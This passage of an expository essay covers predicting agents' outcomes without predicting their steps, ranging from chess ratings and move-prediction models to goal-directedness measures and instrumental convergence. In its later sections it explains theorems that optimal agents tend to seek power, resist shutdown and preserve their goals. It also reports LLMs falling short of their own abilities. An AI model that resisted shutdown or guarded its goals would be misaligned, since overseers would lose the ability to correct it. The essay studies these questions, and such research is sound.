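The observer can also learn which player they are watching, but only from the score. Suppose they start out thinking the expert and the randomiser are equally likely. A list of the player's lefts and rights, however long, leaves the probability of each at 50 per cent. If they learn that the first five choices were all good, the probability that they are watching the expert rises to 32/33, or about 97 per cent, because the randomiser makes five good choices in a row only one time in 32.

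In this game, even a logically omniscient observer could be unable to tell which option is good. If the good option is the box with a coin in it, no amount of reasoning will reveal which box that is. In chess, the rules and the position on the board determine which moves are good, so an observer who knows both can fail to identify those moves only because their ability to work them out is limited.

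### What chess records show

Yudkowsky also asked what he was predicting when he said that Kasparov was a better player than some lesser grandmaster. He would guess the same next move for both, because he could only guess the best move he could find himself. He answered that he was predicting how the game would end. He expected the final position to be one of the many in which Kasparov has won, though he couldn't say which.

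Chess players have a numerical version of this belief in the Elo rating, which is calculated from a player's past results and takes no account of individual moves. Under the standard Elo formula, a player with a lead of $d$ rating points has an expected score of

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 0.99. Someone who knows two ratings 800 points apart can be confident about the result without being able to predict a single move.

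Predicting moves is much harder, even for programs built to do it. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports the best general result so far. Its model, Maia-3, uses the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings. On 884,049 positions from fast games on the website Lichess, its first guess matched the human player's move 57.1 per cent of the time, compared with 51.6 per cent for the original Maia models from 2020. Guessing at random among 20 legal moves would be right only 5 per cent of the time, but both generations of Maia still got more than four moves in ten wrong.

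How often a chess program's moves match those of a strong program is also a poor guide to its strength. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) compares chess programs on positions from human games. The strongest version of Stockfish in the test chose the same move as the strongest version of Leela, another leading program, 47 per cent of the time. It agreed almost as often with two weaker programs: 45 per cent of the time with a version of Stockfish limited to the shallowest possible search, and 46 per cent with a Maia model trained on games by amateurs rated around 1900.

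Moves can be hard to predict partly because many positions have several good ones. Two strong programs can choose different moves in such a position without either making a mistake. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that human moves become easier to predict as the gap in quality between the best move and the second-best widens. So much of the uncertainty about moves concerns choices that make little difference to the result.

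Grandmasters have trouble predicting a superhuman program too. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) gave four of them puzzles in which the correct answer was AlphaZero's move. Three of the players were rated between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth between 2600 and 2700. They found AlphaZero's move in 0, 25, 33 and 38 per cent of the puzzles. The researchers had picked positions that used ideas absent from human games, so the players would find its move more often in ordinary positions. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they found its move in 42 to 58 per cent of a new set of puzzles. Each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in the whole study, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Despite their trouble predicting its moves, the grandmasters had no reason to doubt that AlphaZero would beat them.

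### An imitator that played real games

Something close to RandomBlue exists. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a model trained on 91 million human games. One version, Allie-Policy, estimates how likely a player of its opponent's rating would be to make each move, then picks its own move at random according to those probabilities. The researchers put it and several other versions on Lichess, where people played 7,483 games against them.

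Allie-Policy played about evenly with players rated below 2100, but scored only 11.1 per cent against players rated above 2400. Against opponents rated about 2500, it performed like a player rated 2136. The Elo formula gives a player rated 364 points below an opponent an expected score of 11 per cent.

Another version used the same forecasts but also searched ahead, and searched longer in positions where it predicted a human would think longer. It matched human moves 55.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.7 per cent for Allie-Policy. Against opponents rated about 2500, it performed at the level of a player rated 2528. So two programs almost equally good at predicting human moves performed 392 rating points apart, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 90 per cent of the points.

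The match rates are an imperfect comparison. They are averages over players of every level, and the version that looked ahead had a clearer advantage in predicting players rated 2300 and above. They also count only a program's first guess, while Allie-Policy often plays its second or third.

The random draws explain only part of Allie-Policy's weakness. A third version always played the move it predicted a 2500-rated player was most likely to make, and it performed at 2260 against opponents rated about 2500. Removing the randomness therefore recovered 124 of the missing 364 points. Most of the rest seems to come from not calculating ahead, since the version that calculated ahead closed the gap completely.

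Allie-Policy's even results against weaker players also limit what the thought experiment shows, because drawing moves at random from a forecast does not by itself produce a player worse than the one it imitates. RandomBlue is weak because its forecaster is weak. As one of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out, an imitator built from Kasparov's forecasts of his own moves would be extremely strong.

In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) found that calculation also helps predict the moves of the strongest humans. Carlson's program takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 considers most likely, has Stockfish evaluate them, and adjusts their probabilities. For fast games by players rated above 3000, this raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. The evidence is thin, because only 105 players in the data were that strong after Carlson removed accounts belonging to computer programs and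 suspected cheats. But it fits Vinge's Principle, since the predictions improved when the predictor got better at chess. Being better at chess is still not enough, because Stockfish is far stronger than any human and the program failed to predict about a third of the moves. As Yudkowsky noted, predicting a person's exact moves also means predicting their mistakes, which is a problem of psychology.

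### Pinballs, thermostats and coins

Several readers thought it was commonplace to be able to predict the end of a process but none of its steps, which Yudkowsky had found remarkable. Nobody can work out how a pinball will bounce, but gravity will bring it to the hole at the bottom without any intelligence being involved. A thermostat set to 20°C will keep a room near 20°C, though nobody can say when the heating will come on without knowing the weather and how many people will be in the room. A single coin toss is unpredictable, but in 10,000 tosses there is about a 96 per cent chance that the share of heads will be between 49 and 51 per cent.

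The readers were right that a predictable result does not prove intelligence. But these three systems also have unpredictable steps and a predictable result, so they don't support step 3.

The coin objection applies even to the 20-turn game. The randomiser makes between 6 and 14 good choices about 96 per cent of the time, so its result is also fairly predictable. Similarly, a chess opponent who picks legal moves at random will constantly surprise the observer and lose almost every game. The expert differs from these players because its predictable result is one that a random player hardly ever gets.

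That suggests asking whether random steps would have led to the same result. For the coins and the pinball, they would. The coin tosses are random, and most sequences of 10,000 contain about as many heads as tails. For the pinball, one reader imagined a simplified machine of tubes, where the ball goes left or right at random at each junction. Every route leads down to the hole, so the probabilities at the junctions don't matter. In the 20-turn game, by contrast, only one sequence in 1,048,576 consists entirely of good choices, and the expert finds it every time.

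A thermostat's actions can also be unpredictable while their result is predictable. In a simplified example, a room needs heating in half the hours. Heating it when it doesn't need heat makes it one degree warmer, and failing to heat it when it does makes it one degree cooler. A thermostat makes neither mistake. A random switch that is on for half the hours makes a mistake half the time, and after 200 hours the temperature will typically be about 10 degrees off. An observer who doesn't know the weather would give "on" a probability of 1/2 in any given hour with either device. The results differ because the thermostat's actions, like the expert's, are correlated with a fact that the observer can't see.

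Another way to tell the cases apart is to interfere and see whether the system compensates. Opening a window in winter makes the thermostat run the heating for longer, and the temperature recovers if the boiler is powerful enough. Replacing the fair coin with one that lands heads 60 per cent of the time moves the share of heads to 60 per cent, and it stays there. If the hole in the pinball machine is plugged, the ball comes to rest against the plug and doesn't take another route out. Kasparov, made to start without a knight, would play different moves and still beat a weak amateur.

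The reader who raised the thermostat concluded that nothing here is mysterious. A control system adjusts its actions to the circumstances to produce a result, so the actions can vary while the result stays the same. This seems correct, and it applies to chess champions as much as to heating. But the two differ in how well an observer can predict their actions. Anyone who can see the thermometer and the setting can say what the thermostat will do next, and is uncertain only about the weather. Someone playing Kasparov can see the whole board and still doesn't know what he will do. The thermostat also has only one way of dealing with trouble, so it keeps signalling for heat even if the boiler breaks down.

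*Relative Abstracted Agency* treats this difference as a matter of degree, and as relative to the person making the prediction. It places ways of modelling a system on a spectrum. At one end, the modeller predicts outcomes that rank highly by the system's goals, with little attention to how the system reaches them, and at the other end, the modeller simulates the system. Where a system belongs depends on which methods work best for a reasonably efficient modeller. An engineer with a thermometer can easily predict a thermostat from its mechanism. A weak chess player gets almost nothing from trying to simulate Deep Blue, and predicts much better by assuming that it plays to win.

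## What a known goal does to the probabilities

Predicting a result from a goal works outside chess too. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction but is confident of arriving. Yudkowsky noted that this confidence depends on the friend wanting the visitor to catch the flight, being good enough at planning a drive, and knowing the city. More generally, predicting what an agent will bring about requires knowing its goal, its competence and its beliefs about the world.

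### How much the goal is worth

Suppose the drive passes ten junctions with three choices at each, and 500 of the $3^{10}$ = 59,049 possible routes end at the airport. A driver who chose at random at every junction would arrive there 0.85 per cent of the time, while a competent driver heading for the airport would almost always arrive.

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky turned this kind of gap into a number. Rank the possible outcomes by how strongly the agent favours them, and count those at least as good as the one it reached. If there are $k$ of them out of $n$, the agent's optimisation power is

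$$\log_2\frac{n}{k} \text{ bits.}$$

When some outcomes would be more likely than others without an agent, he used their probabilities instead of counting them. For the drive, the result is $\log_2(59{,}049/500)$, or about 6.9 bits.

By the same figures, someone who gives every route equal probability has 15.8 bits of uncertainty about which one the car will take. Learning that the driver will certainly reach the airport removes 6.9 bits. About 9 bits remain, more than half the original uncertainty, because the car could still take any of 500 routes.

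The 6.9 bits measure how small the target is, which is a poor guide to the driver's skill. If half of all routes led to the airport, even the best driver in the world would score only one bit. Readers of Yudkowsky's post offered more extreme cases. A machine whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads can score no more than one bit, even if it vaporises the coin. A few lines of code can print ten million alternating ones and zeros, and the program scores 9,999,999 bits because only two strings of that length alternate. Yudkowsky replied that the second task looks easy only because people see the pattern at once, and he agreed that what impresses humans is more complicated than his measure. This limitation doesn't undermine a forecast, which depends on how reliably the agent hits the target and not on how hard the target is to hit.

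The forecaster must name the goal before seeing the result. Otherwise, anyone could toss a coin 30 times and claim that something wanted that exact sequence, which would amount to 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky's remedy was to count the bits needed to state the goal. Naming the sequence takes 30 bits and saves 30, so the supposed goal explains nothing. Naming the airport as one of 1,000 possible destinations takes about 10 bits but saves 6.9 on every trip, so by the second trip the hypothesis has saved more bits than it took to state.

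One reader pointed out that a high score is not always evidence of an agent. If every agent that might be at work would score at least 100 bits, then a score of 10 bits is evidence against all of them, even though a score that high would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the actual result's probability with the agent to its probability without the agent. For the airport, if a competent driver arrives 99 per cent of the time, that ratio is about 117 to 1.

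### The least committal forecast

Observers can rarely be certain that an agent will succeed, but they may know how well it does on average. To express this, we need a utility function $U$, which assigns each outcome $x$ a number $U(x)$ measuring how strongly the agent favours it. Suppose the observer knows only that the agent's average utility is $u$. The maximum entropy principle, whose critics we discussed earlier, then picks the most spread-out probability distribution with that average.

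To find it, maximise $-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$ subject to two conditions, that the probabilities add up to 1 and that $\sum_x p(x)U(x)=u$. The standard method gives each condition a multiplier, here $a$ and $b$, and sets the derivative with respect to each $p(x)$ to zero:

$$-\ln p(x)-1-a+b\,U(x)=0.$$

So $\ln p(x)$ equals $b\,U(x)$ plus a constant, and

$$p(x)=\frac{e^{b\,U(x)}}{\sum_y e^{b\,U(y)}}.$$

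The number $b$ is the value that makes the average utility equal $u$, and a higher $u$ requires a higher $b$. As an example, suppose there are ten outcomes, one with utility 1 and nine with utility 0.

| $b$ | Favoured outcome | Each of the other nine | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.6% | 11.0% | 3.2 bits |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 3.3 bits |
| 1 | 23% | 8.5% | 3.2 bits |
| 3 | 69% | 3.4% | 1.9 bits |
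| 5 | 94% | 0.6% | 0.5 bits |

The formula adds little in this example. When utilities are only 0 or 1, the average utility is the probability of the favoured outcome, so the formula returns the 69 per cent the observer put in and splits the remainder evenly among the other outcomes. It adds more when outcomes vary by degree. If the utilities are 0, 1 and 2 and $b$ is 3, each extra unit of utility multiplies the probability by about 20, so the observer predicts that the agent will make small mistakes much more often than large ones.

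That assumption about how agents fail can be wrong, but it is more realistic than assuming that they never fail. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback of the classical picture of utility maximisers. With a finite $b$, the agent can fall short.

At $b=0$, the formula gives the uniform distribution, and the agent reaches its favoured outcome only as often as it would by chance. In this model, assigning equal probabilities therefore means claiming that the agent's goal has no influence on what happens. For the driver, it means claiming that someone who sets out for the airport gets there 0.85 per cent of the time.

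Being unsure about $b$ doesn't lead back to equal probabilities either. An observer who thinks that 0, 3 and 5 are equally likely values should give the favoured outcome 58 per cent, the average of the three forecasts. An observer who thinks the agent is as likely to work against the goal, with $b=-3$, as towards it, with $b=3$, should still give that outcome 35 per cent, because avoidance can lower a probability of 10 per cent by at most 10 percentage points, while pursuit can raise it by far more. To get back to 10 per cent, the observer would have to consider avoidance about six times as likely as pursuit. All this assumes that the observer knows which outcome the goal concerns.

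### Forecasting one step at a time

An agent usually reaches an outcome through a series of actions, and the exponential formula gives probabilities for those actions too. Suppose the car is at a junction with two more to come, and the driver can go left, straight on or right at each. Each choice at this junction leaves nine ways to finish the drive. Six of the nine reach the airport after a left turn, two after going straight on and one after a right turn. Suppose also that the driver is 100 times as likely to take a given route that reaches the airport as a given route that doesn't ($b=4.6$). The weights are then $6\times100+3=603$ for left, 207 for straight on and 108 for right. Dividing by the total of 918 gives 66, 23 and 12 per cent, while the probability of reaching the airport is 900/918, or 98 per cent. The observer can therefore be nearly certain of the destination, even though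 a prediction that the car will turn left here would be wrong about a third of the time.

This forecast gives left a higher probability only because more of the successful routes start that way. Real drivers tend to care about time as well, and an observer who knows this can include time in the utility function. Without that knowledge, the forecast spreads its probability over routes that no sensible driver would choose.

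The computer scientist Brian Ziebart developed this approach into a method for inferring goals from behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes how the observer picks some features of the behaviour, then finds the most random way of acting that matches the agent on those features. The result has the exponential form, with a weight on each feature, and the observer reads the weights as the agent's utility function.

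Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2011), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games*, extended the approach to several agents who affect each other. Their measure of entropy conditions each action only on what has already happened, since a driver can't respond to roadworks that are still out of sight. They looked for the highest-entropy pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by deviating. They proved that this forecast has the smallest worst-case penalty when the forecaster knows only that the players are in an equilibrium of this kind.

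One of their examples is the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to stay on course or swerve. If both stay, each gets 0. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. If all four combinations are equally likely, a player gets 2 on average whether they stay or swerve, so neither has a reason to deviate. The least committal forecast is therefore 1/4 for each combination, even though the forecaster knows exactly what both players want.

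So equal probabilities can be correct for agents with known goals. Here they follow from the payoffs, and a small change would remove them. If the only player to swerve got 2 instead of 1, swerving would be worth 2.5 on average, compared with 2 for staying, and equal probabilities would no longer be an equilibrium.

### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. MacDermott and colleagues made this into a measurement. They took a proposed utility function, worked out the exponential forecast for every value of $b$, and chose the value that best predicts what the system really does. The system's score is the improvement over a forecaster who gives every option the same probability:

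$$\max_b\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\left(\log_2 \pi_b(d_t\mid s_t)-\log_2\frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right].$$

Here $d_t$ is the system's decision at step $t$, $s_t$ is the situation it responds to, $n_t$ is the number of options, and $\pi_b$ is the exponential forecast. The average is over the system's actual behaviour.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that always does so scores 1 bit. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which make these 0.19 and 0.69.) Like the players in the 20-turn game, both mice go left half the time, but their scores differ because the score depends on how each choice relates to where the cheese is.

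In the airport example, the measure matches Yudkowsky's. A driver who always arrives scores 6.9 bits, whether they vary the route or take the same one every day, and a driver who turns at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because they are equally far from random. MacDermott and colleagues noted that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

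They also tested the measure in a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent heads for a goal square beside a cliff and wind sometimes pushes it off course. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent act randomly more often. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to four, although the agent still acted optimally. More ways of acting satisfy an easier goal, so success is weaker evidence of what the agent is aiming at. When they had a computer search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked like an agent with a narrower goal.

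The score depends heavily on what the observer decides to measure. If the observer has enough freedom in choosing the utility function, any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues warned that scoring a language model on the text it produces would therefore reveal little. A system can also get a misleadingly low score if it pursues something the observer didn't think to measure. Computing the score requires running other ways of acting in the same environment, which may take too much computation outside small grids. The score also averages over the situations the system meets, so it may not carry over to new ones.

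*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that the definition is too permissive without further qualifications. One of its test cases is a stone that supposedly craves cheese. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. The 2025 paper accepts that this may exclude the stone, but also considers altered versions of the example. Such an implausible goal does little harm to forecasting if it predicts no better than "the stone stays where it is".

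### Effort and ability in language models

In the exponential formula, a low $b$ could mean that an agent is unable to reach its goal or that it isn't trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two. They compared a model's performance with two benchmarks, which were choosing at random and making full use of the abilities the model had shown on smaller tasks:

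$$\frac{\text{actual}-\text{random}}{\text{full use of ability}-\text{random}}.$$

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, with an error of around 10 per cent each time. Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, and the model would average 17 cm if it measured as well as it could. If it actually averages 16 cm, halfway between the two, it scores 0.5. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

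Most of the eight models scored below 1 on some tasks. All eight took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" only partly closed the gap.

The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025 on models that developers have since replaced, so the scores are out of date. The method also assumes that models make a full effort on the small tasks, and it covers only the goal in the prompt. An observer can predict whether this model will build a good tower from its record alone. But if someone is about to change the instructions or the training, the forecast also depends on why the model failed, because a model that already has the ability could improve a great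 deal without learning anything new.

### An agent with a false map

Suppose the city has moved its airport, but the driver's map still shows the old site. The driver still wants to catch the flight and follows the map as well as ever. If 500 routes lead to the old site, the driver will take one of them 99 per cent of the time. If the other 1 per cent is spread evenly over the remaining routes, and 500 of those lead to the new airport, the chance of reaching it is about 0.0085 per cent, a hundredth of the random driver's chance. Because the driver is competent and the map is wrong, the driver predictably ends up in the wrong place.

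The forecast should therefore use the results that the agent expects from its actions, whatever their real results are. If $M$ is the agent's model of the world, the probability of action $a$ becomes

$$p(a)\propto e^{\,b\,\mathbb{E}_M[U\mid a]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_M[U\mid a]$ is the average utility that the action would have if $M$ were true. The observer then uses their own knowledge of the city to work out where those actions lead. This formula contains the three things the airport visitor needed, with the goal in $U$, the competence in $b$ and the beliefs in $M$. It describes a single plan made in advance. A driver who notices that there are no planes at the old site will correct the map and set off again, which makes the new airport likely after all.

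Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for inaccurate internal maps in a language model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate grids with walls. They then trained a second network to reconstruct the grid as the model represented it, using the model's internal activity. The reconstructions had about 70 per cent of squares correct. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were correct in the reconstructed one.

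Some of the model's errors may therefore be sensible steps on a bad map, but the figure overstates how many, because a wrong move will sometimes be right on a different map by luck. Across all moves, the model's choices fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, at about 87 against 82.5 per cent, although the fit improved when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal. Directly altering the model's internal activity didn't reliably change its moves, so the researchers could not show that the map causes the behaviour.

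An observer who can't look inside the agent has to infer the map from its past actions, which may be impossible even with perfect records. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI knows exactly how well each one has worked, and its goal is to help as many patients as possible. The example has five equally common kinds of patient, two of which have good blood pressure. Treatment A works for one of those two kinds and treatment B for both. Each treatment also works for one of the other three kinds. So A helps 40 per cent of patients and B helps 60 per cent, and the AI chooses B.

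A hospital then uses the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how three of the five kinds of patient respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good. Depending on how they respond, A could help from 20 to 80 per cent of patients, and B from 40 to 100 per cent. One model that fits all the data predicts that B will help 80 per cent of patients and A 20 per cent, while another predicts that A will help 80 per cent and B 40 per cent. An observer who knows the AI's goal, its competence and its entire record still can't predict which treatment it will choose, because the observer can't tell from the record which model the AI uses.

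Bellot and colleagues worked out exactly when the record rules out a decision. It depends largely on how common the new conditions were in the old data. If 95 per cent of patients had already had good blood pressure, the unseen cases could change each treatment's success rate by at most 5 percentage points, so a lead of 20 points among the cases already seen would rule out the other treatment. When the record rules out neither treatment, their result gives no probability for either, so it doesn't support giving each 50 per cent.

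The wider the variety of goals an agent can achieve, the narrower the range of models it could have of its environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if the variety is wide enough, the agent's choices determine a model of how the environment works, with a limit on the error. Similarly, a driver who reliably reaches addresses all over a city must have a fairly accurate map of it, while one who has only ever driven to the airport might know a single road. The proof uses goals that the agent can meet in either of two ways, one of which requires an event to happen more than a certain number of times in $n$ attempts. The agent's first action shows which way it has chosen, so by varying the required number, an observer can work out the probability that the agent's choices imply for the event.

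## What can be predicted when the goal is unknown

All of these forecasts need a goal, or at least a short list of goals to test. An observer who has no idea what an agent wants can still make a forecast for each goal it might have, then average the forecasts, giving more weight to the likelier goals:

$$P(a)=\sum_g P(g)\,P(a\mid g).$$

Here $P(g)$ is the observer's probability that the agent has goal $g$, and $P(a\mid g)$ is the forecast probability of action $a$ if it does. An observer who considers all goals equally likely can still consider some actions more likely than others, as a small example shows.

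### Three endings and two first steps

An agent can take either of two first steps. One leads to ending A, and the other leads to a choice between endings B and C. An observer doesn't know which ending the agent wants, so they treat each ending's utility as an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties. The agent knows its own utilities and always chooses the ending it likes best.

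There are six ways to rank the three endings from best to worst, all equally likely. A ranks first in two of them. In the other four, the agent does better by keeping its choice open, so it does this with probability 2/3. Each ending still has a probability of 1/3.

An observer who treats the endings as equally likely must therefore give the possible first steps unequal probabilities. Giving the first steps even odds would mean giving A a probability of 1/2, and so claiming to know that the agent is more likely to want A than B.

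In chess, Deep Blue's opponent can predict the result but not the moves, whereas here the first step is easier to predict than the ending. The ending has 1.58 bits of uncertainty, the maximum for three possibilities, while the first step has 0.92 bits, slightly less than a coin toss. Adding endings widens the gap. If the choice that keeps options open leads to $k$ endings instead of two, the agent takes it with probability $k/(k+1)$. With 100 such endings, that probability is 99 per cent, but an observer has only a 1 in 101 chance of guessing the ending.

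The prediction is only as good as the assumed spread of goals. Suppose the agent's designers were trying to make it want A, and the observer thinks there is an even chance that they succeeded. If they failed, the observer spreads the goals as before. The probability that the agent keeps its choice open is now

$$\tfrac12\times 0+\tfrac12\times\tfrac23=\tfrac13.$$

The observer first expected the agent to keep its choice open, but now expects it to head straight for A. A 1 in 4 chance that the designers succeeded is enough to bring the odds on the first step back to even.

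### Theorems about power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known predictions about agents with unknown goals. He held that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, but that agents with many different final goals would favour some of the same means, a claim known as instrumental convergence. The means he listed were survival, keeping one's current goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Other writers have added power to this list.

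In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalised part of this claim. They used a standard model from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical rewards. In this model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal agent collects as much reward as possible, though it may give later rewards less weight.

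To define what "most" goals favour, the paper considers every version of a reward function that assigns the same rewards to the states in a different order. If three endings have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, there are six versions, one for each of the six orders above.

Now compare two actions, $a$ and $a'$. Suppose that, after some states swap labels, everything the agent could do following $a'$ is also something it could do following $a$. In the three-ending example, swapping A and B has this effect. Suppose also that the agent can reach the states involved only through these two actions or equivalent ones. Turner and colleagues proved that, among the versions $R'$ of any reward function,

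$$\#\{R' : \text{only } a \text{ is optimal}\}\ \ge\ \#\{R' : \text{only } a' \text{ is optimal}\},$$

where "only" compares these two actions. If $a$ also offers something extra that would be the best choice for some reward function, there are reward functions for which the inequality is strict.

Turner and colleagues proved a related result for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. If such an agent could stay forever in any of several states, then for any one of those states, most versions of a reward function lead the agent to settle in a different one. An agent can't leave the shutdown state, so it must avoid shutdown if it would do better elsewhere. They concluded that optimal agents of this kind tend to resist being switched off.

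"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a position as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a position that leads to only one outcome has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A position that offers a choice between two outcomes has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. An optimal agent does not always move to the position with more power. In one small environment in the paper, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and the alternative to 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with a probability of 1/3, because it is a detour for most goals.

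The theorems count versions of a reward function, which may not be equally likely. Turner and colleagues noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which is the kind of information that reduced 2/3 to 1/3 above. They also cautioned that programs rarely learn to act optimally and, in many real tasks, can't observe the complete state of the world.

### Agents that can be redirected

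Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They showed that the key property is retargetability, which means that changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect a decision-making procedure from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose reshuffling can turn each setting that leads to outcomes in set X into $n$ settings that lead to set Y, with no setting counted twice. Then the settings that lead to Y outnumber those that lead to X by at least $n$ to one.

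The paper's first example is the video game Pac-Man, with a deadly ghost on the left and a cherry and an apple on the right. These three endings can be ranked in six ways, and an agent that goes for its favourite survives under four of them. An agent that picks an ending at random also survives two times in three. An agent that always runs into the ghost, whatever its settings, isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

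Choosing an outcome at random differs from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and randomly turning the steering wheel. If one of two directions is fatal, an agent that tosses a coin between left and right will survive only half the time.

A similar distinction can reverse the forecast in another game, Montezuma's Revenge, where the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose the player will die unless it goes down the ladder. If the settings rank the five actions, four times as many favour one of the other actions as favour going down. If the settings rank the final results, most favour going down, because a live player can reach many more results. So an observer has to decide what the goals rank before treating them all alike.

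Montezuma's Revenge also shows how the effect can grow with ability. DQN, an early game-playing program, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards could not have sent it to another room. A better explorer can find a sword a few rooms away, and it will leave the first room if the sword is worth more than the key there. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that more impressive learning methods will generally be easier to redirect. If they are right, greater ability makes at least one kind of behaviour more predictable when the goal is unknown.

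Turner later warned against applying these results to trained networks, because the results treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In training, rewards control how the network's internal settings change after each decision. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that this affects how the network behaves in new situations but does not ensure that it will try to get reward there. According to a footnote in a later version of the 2021 paper, which Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results* reproduces, a reward function sometimes roughly describes a trained agent's goals, as in chess with a reward for winning, and sometimes doesn't.

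Turner eventually called the focus on optimal behaviour misleading, and said that thinking of AI systems as reward maximisers had led him to misspend thousands of hours proving power-seeking theorems. He still thought the theorems had some relevance to an agent that plans using its own utility function. But a forecast for such an agent has to average over the utility functions that training might give it, and these could be distributed very differently from the reward functions people might write down.

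### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) set aside where goals come from and asked what random desires would imply about the choices of a superintelligent agent called Sia. He assumed that an observer expects her to value every possible world equally on average, thinks she is as likely to value a world above that average as the same distance below it, and can learn nothing about her opinion of one world from her opinion of another.

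Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either act in a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, however complex the situation. Gallow found three biases in choices with more acts or more stages.

The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act whose result is certain might be very good or very bad by Sia's standards, whereas a gamble averages good and bad results, so it is less likely to be her best option. Suppose two acts have certain results, a third leads to one of four results with equal probability, and Sia's utilities follow a bell curve. The gamble is then her best option 28 per cent of the time, and each of the other acts 36 per cent. Gallow proved that, when Sia can care about which act she performs as well as what follows, each of three acts has at least a 25 per cent chance of being her best option.

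Sia also leans towards acts that give her more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, she is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one. This is the three-ending example with more stages. If there are ten prizes and nothing else matters to her, she takes the first only if it is her favourite, so there is a 90 per cent chance that she waits.

The remaining bias is towards Sia keeping her current desires. Suppose she can either keep them and choose between $a$ and $b$, or adopt new ones that will make her choose $a$. She might care about which desires she has as well as whether she gets $a$ or $b$, so there are three possible results, and she keeps her desires in two of them. If her utilities for the three results come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

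Even this last bias is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argued that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is irrational if it neglects the means to a goal it has, but once it has given up the goal, neglecting those means is no longer irrational. This argument affects what counts as irrational more than what we should predict. Gallow's Sia keeps her desires because she judges possible futures by what she wants now, and an agent that judges them this way will usually behave as he describes, whether or not rationality requires it.

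Gallow did not find a general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which are survival, better thinking, better technology and more resources. If Sia cannot foresee what she would choose after improving her own mind, the improvement leaves more to chance. A bias towards having more choices later can also count against survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a 1 in 6 chance of killing her and gives her the same choice again if she survives. Playing allows many more possible plans than stopping, so if her desires are random, she is much more likely to play.

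He also pointed out that an outcome can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

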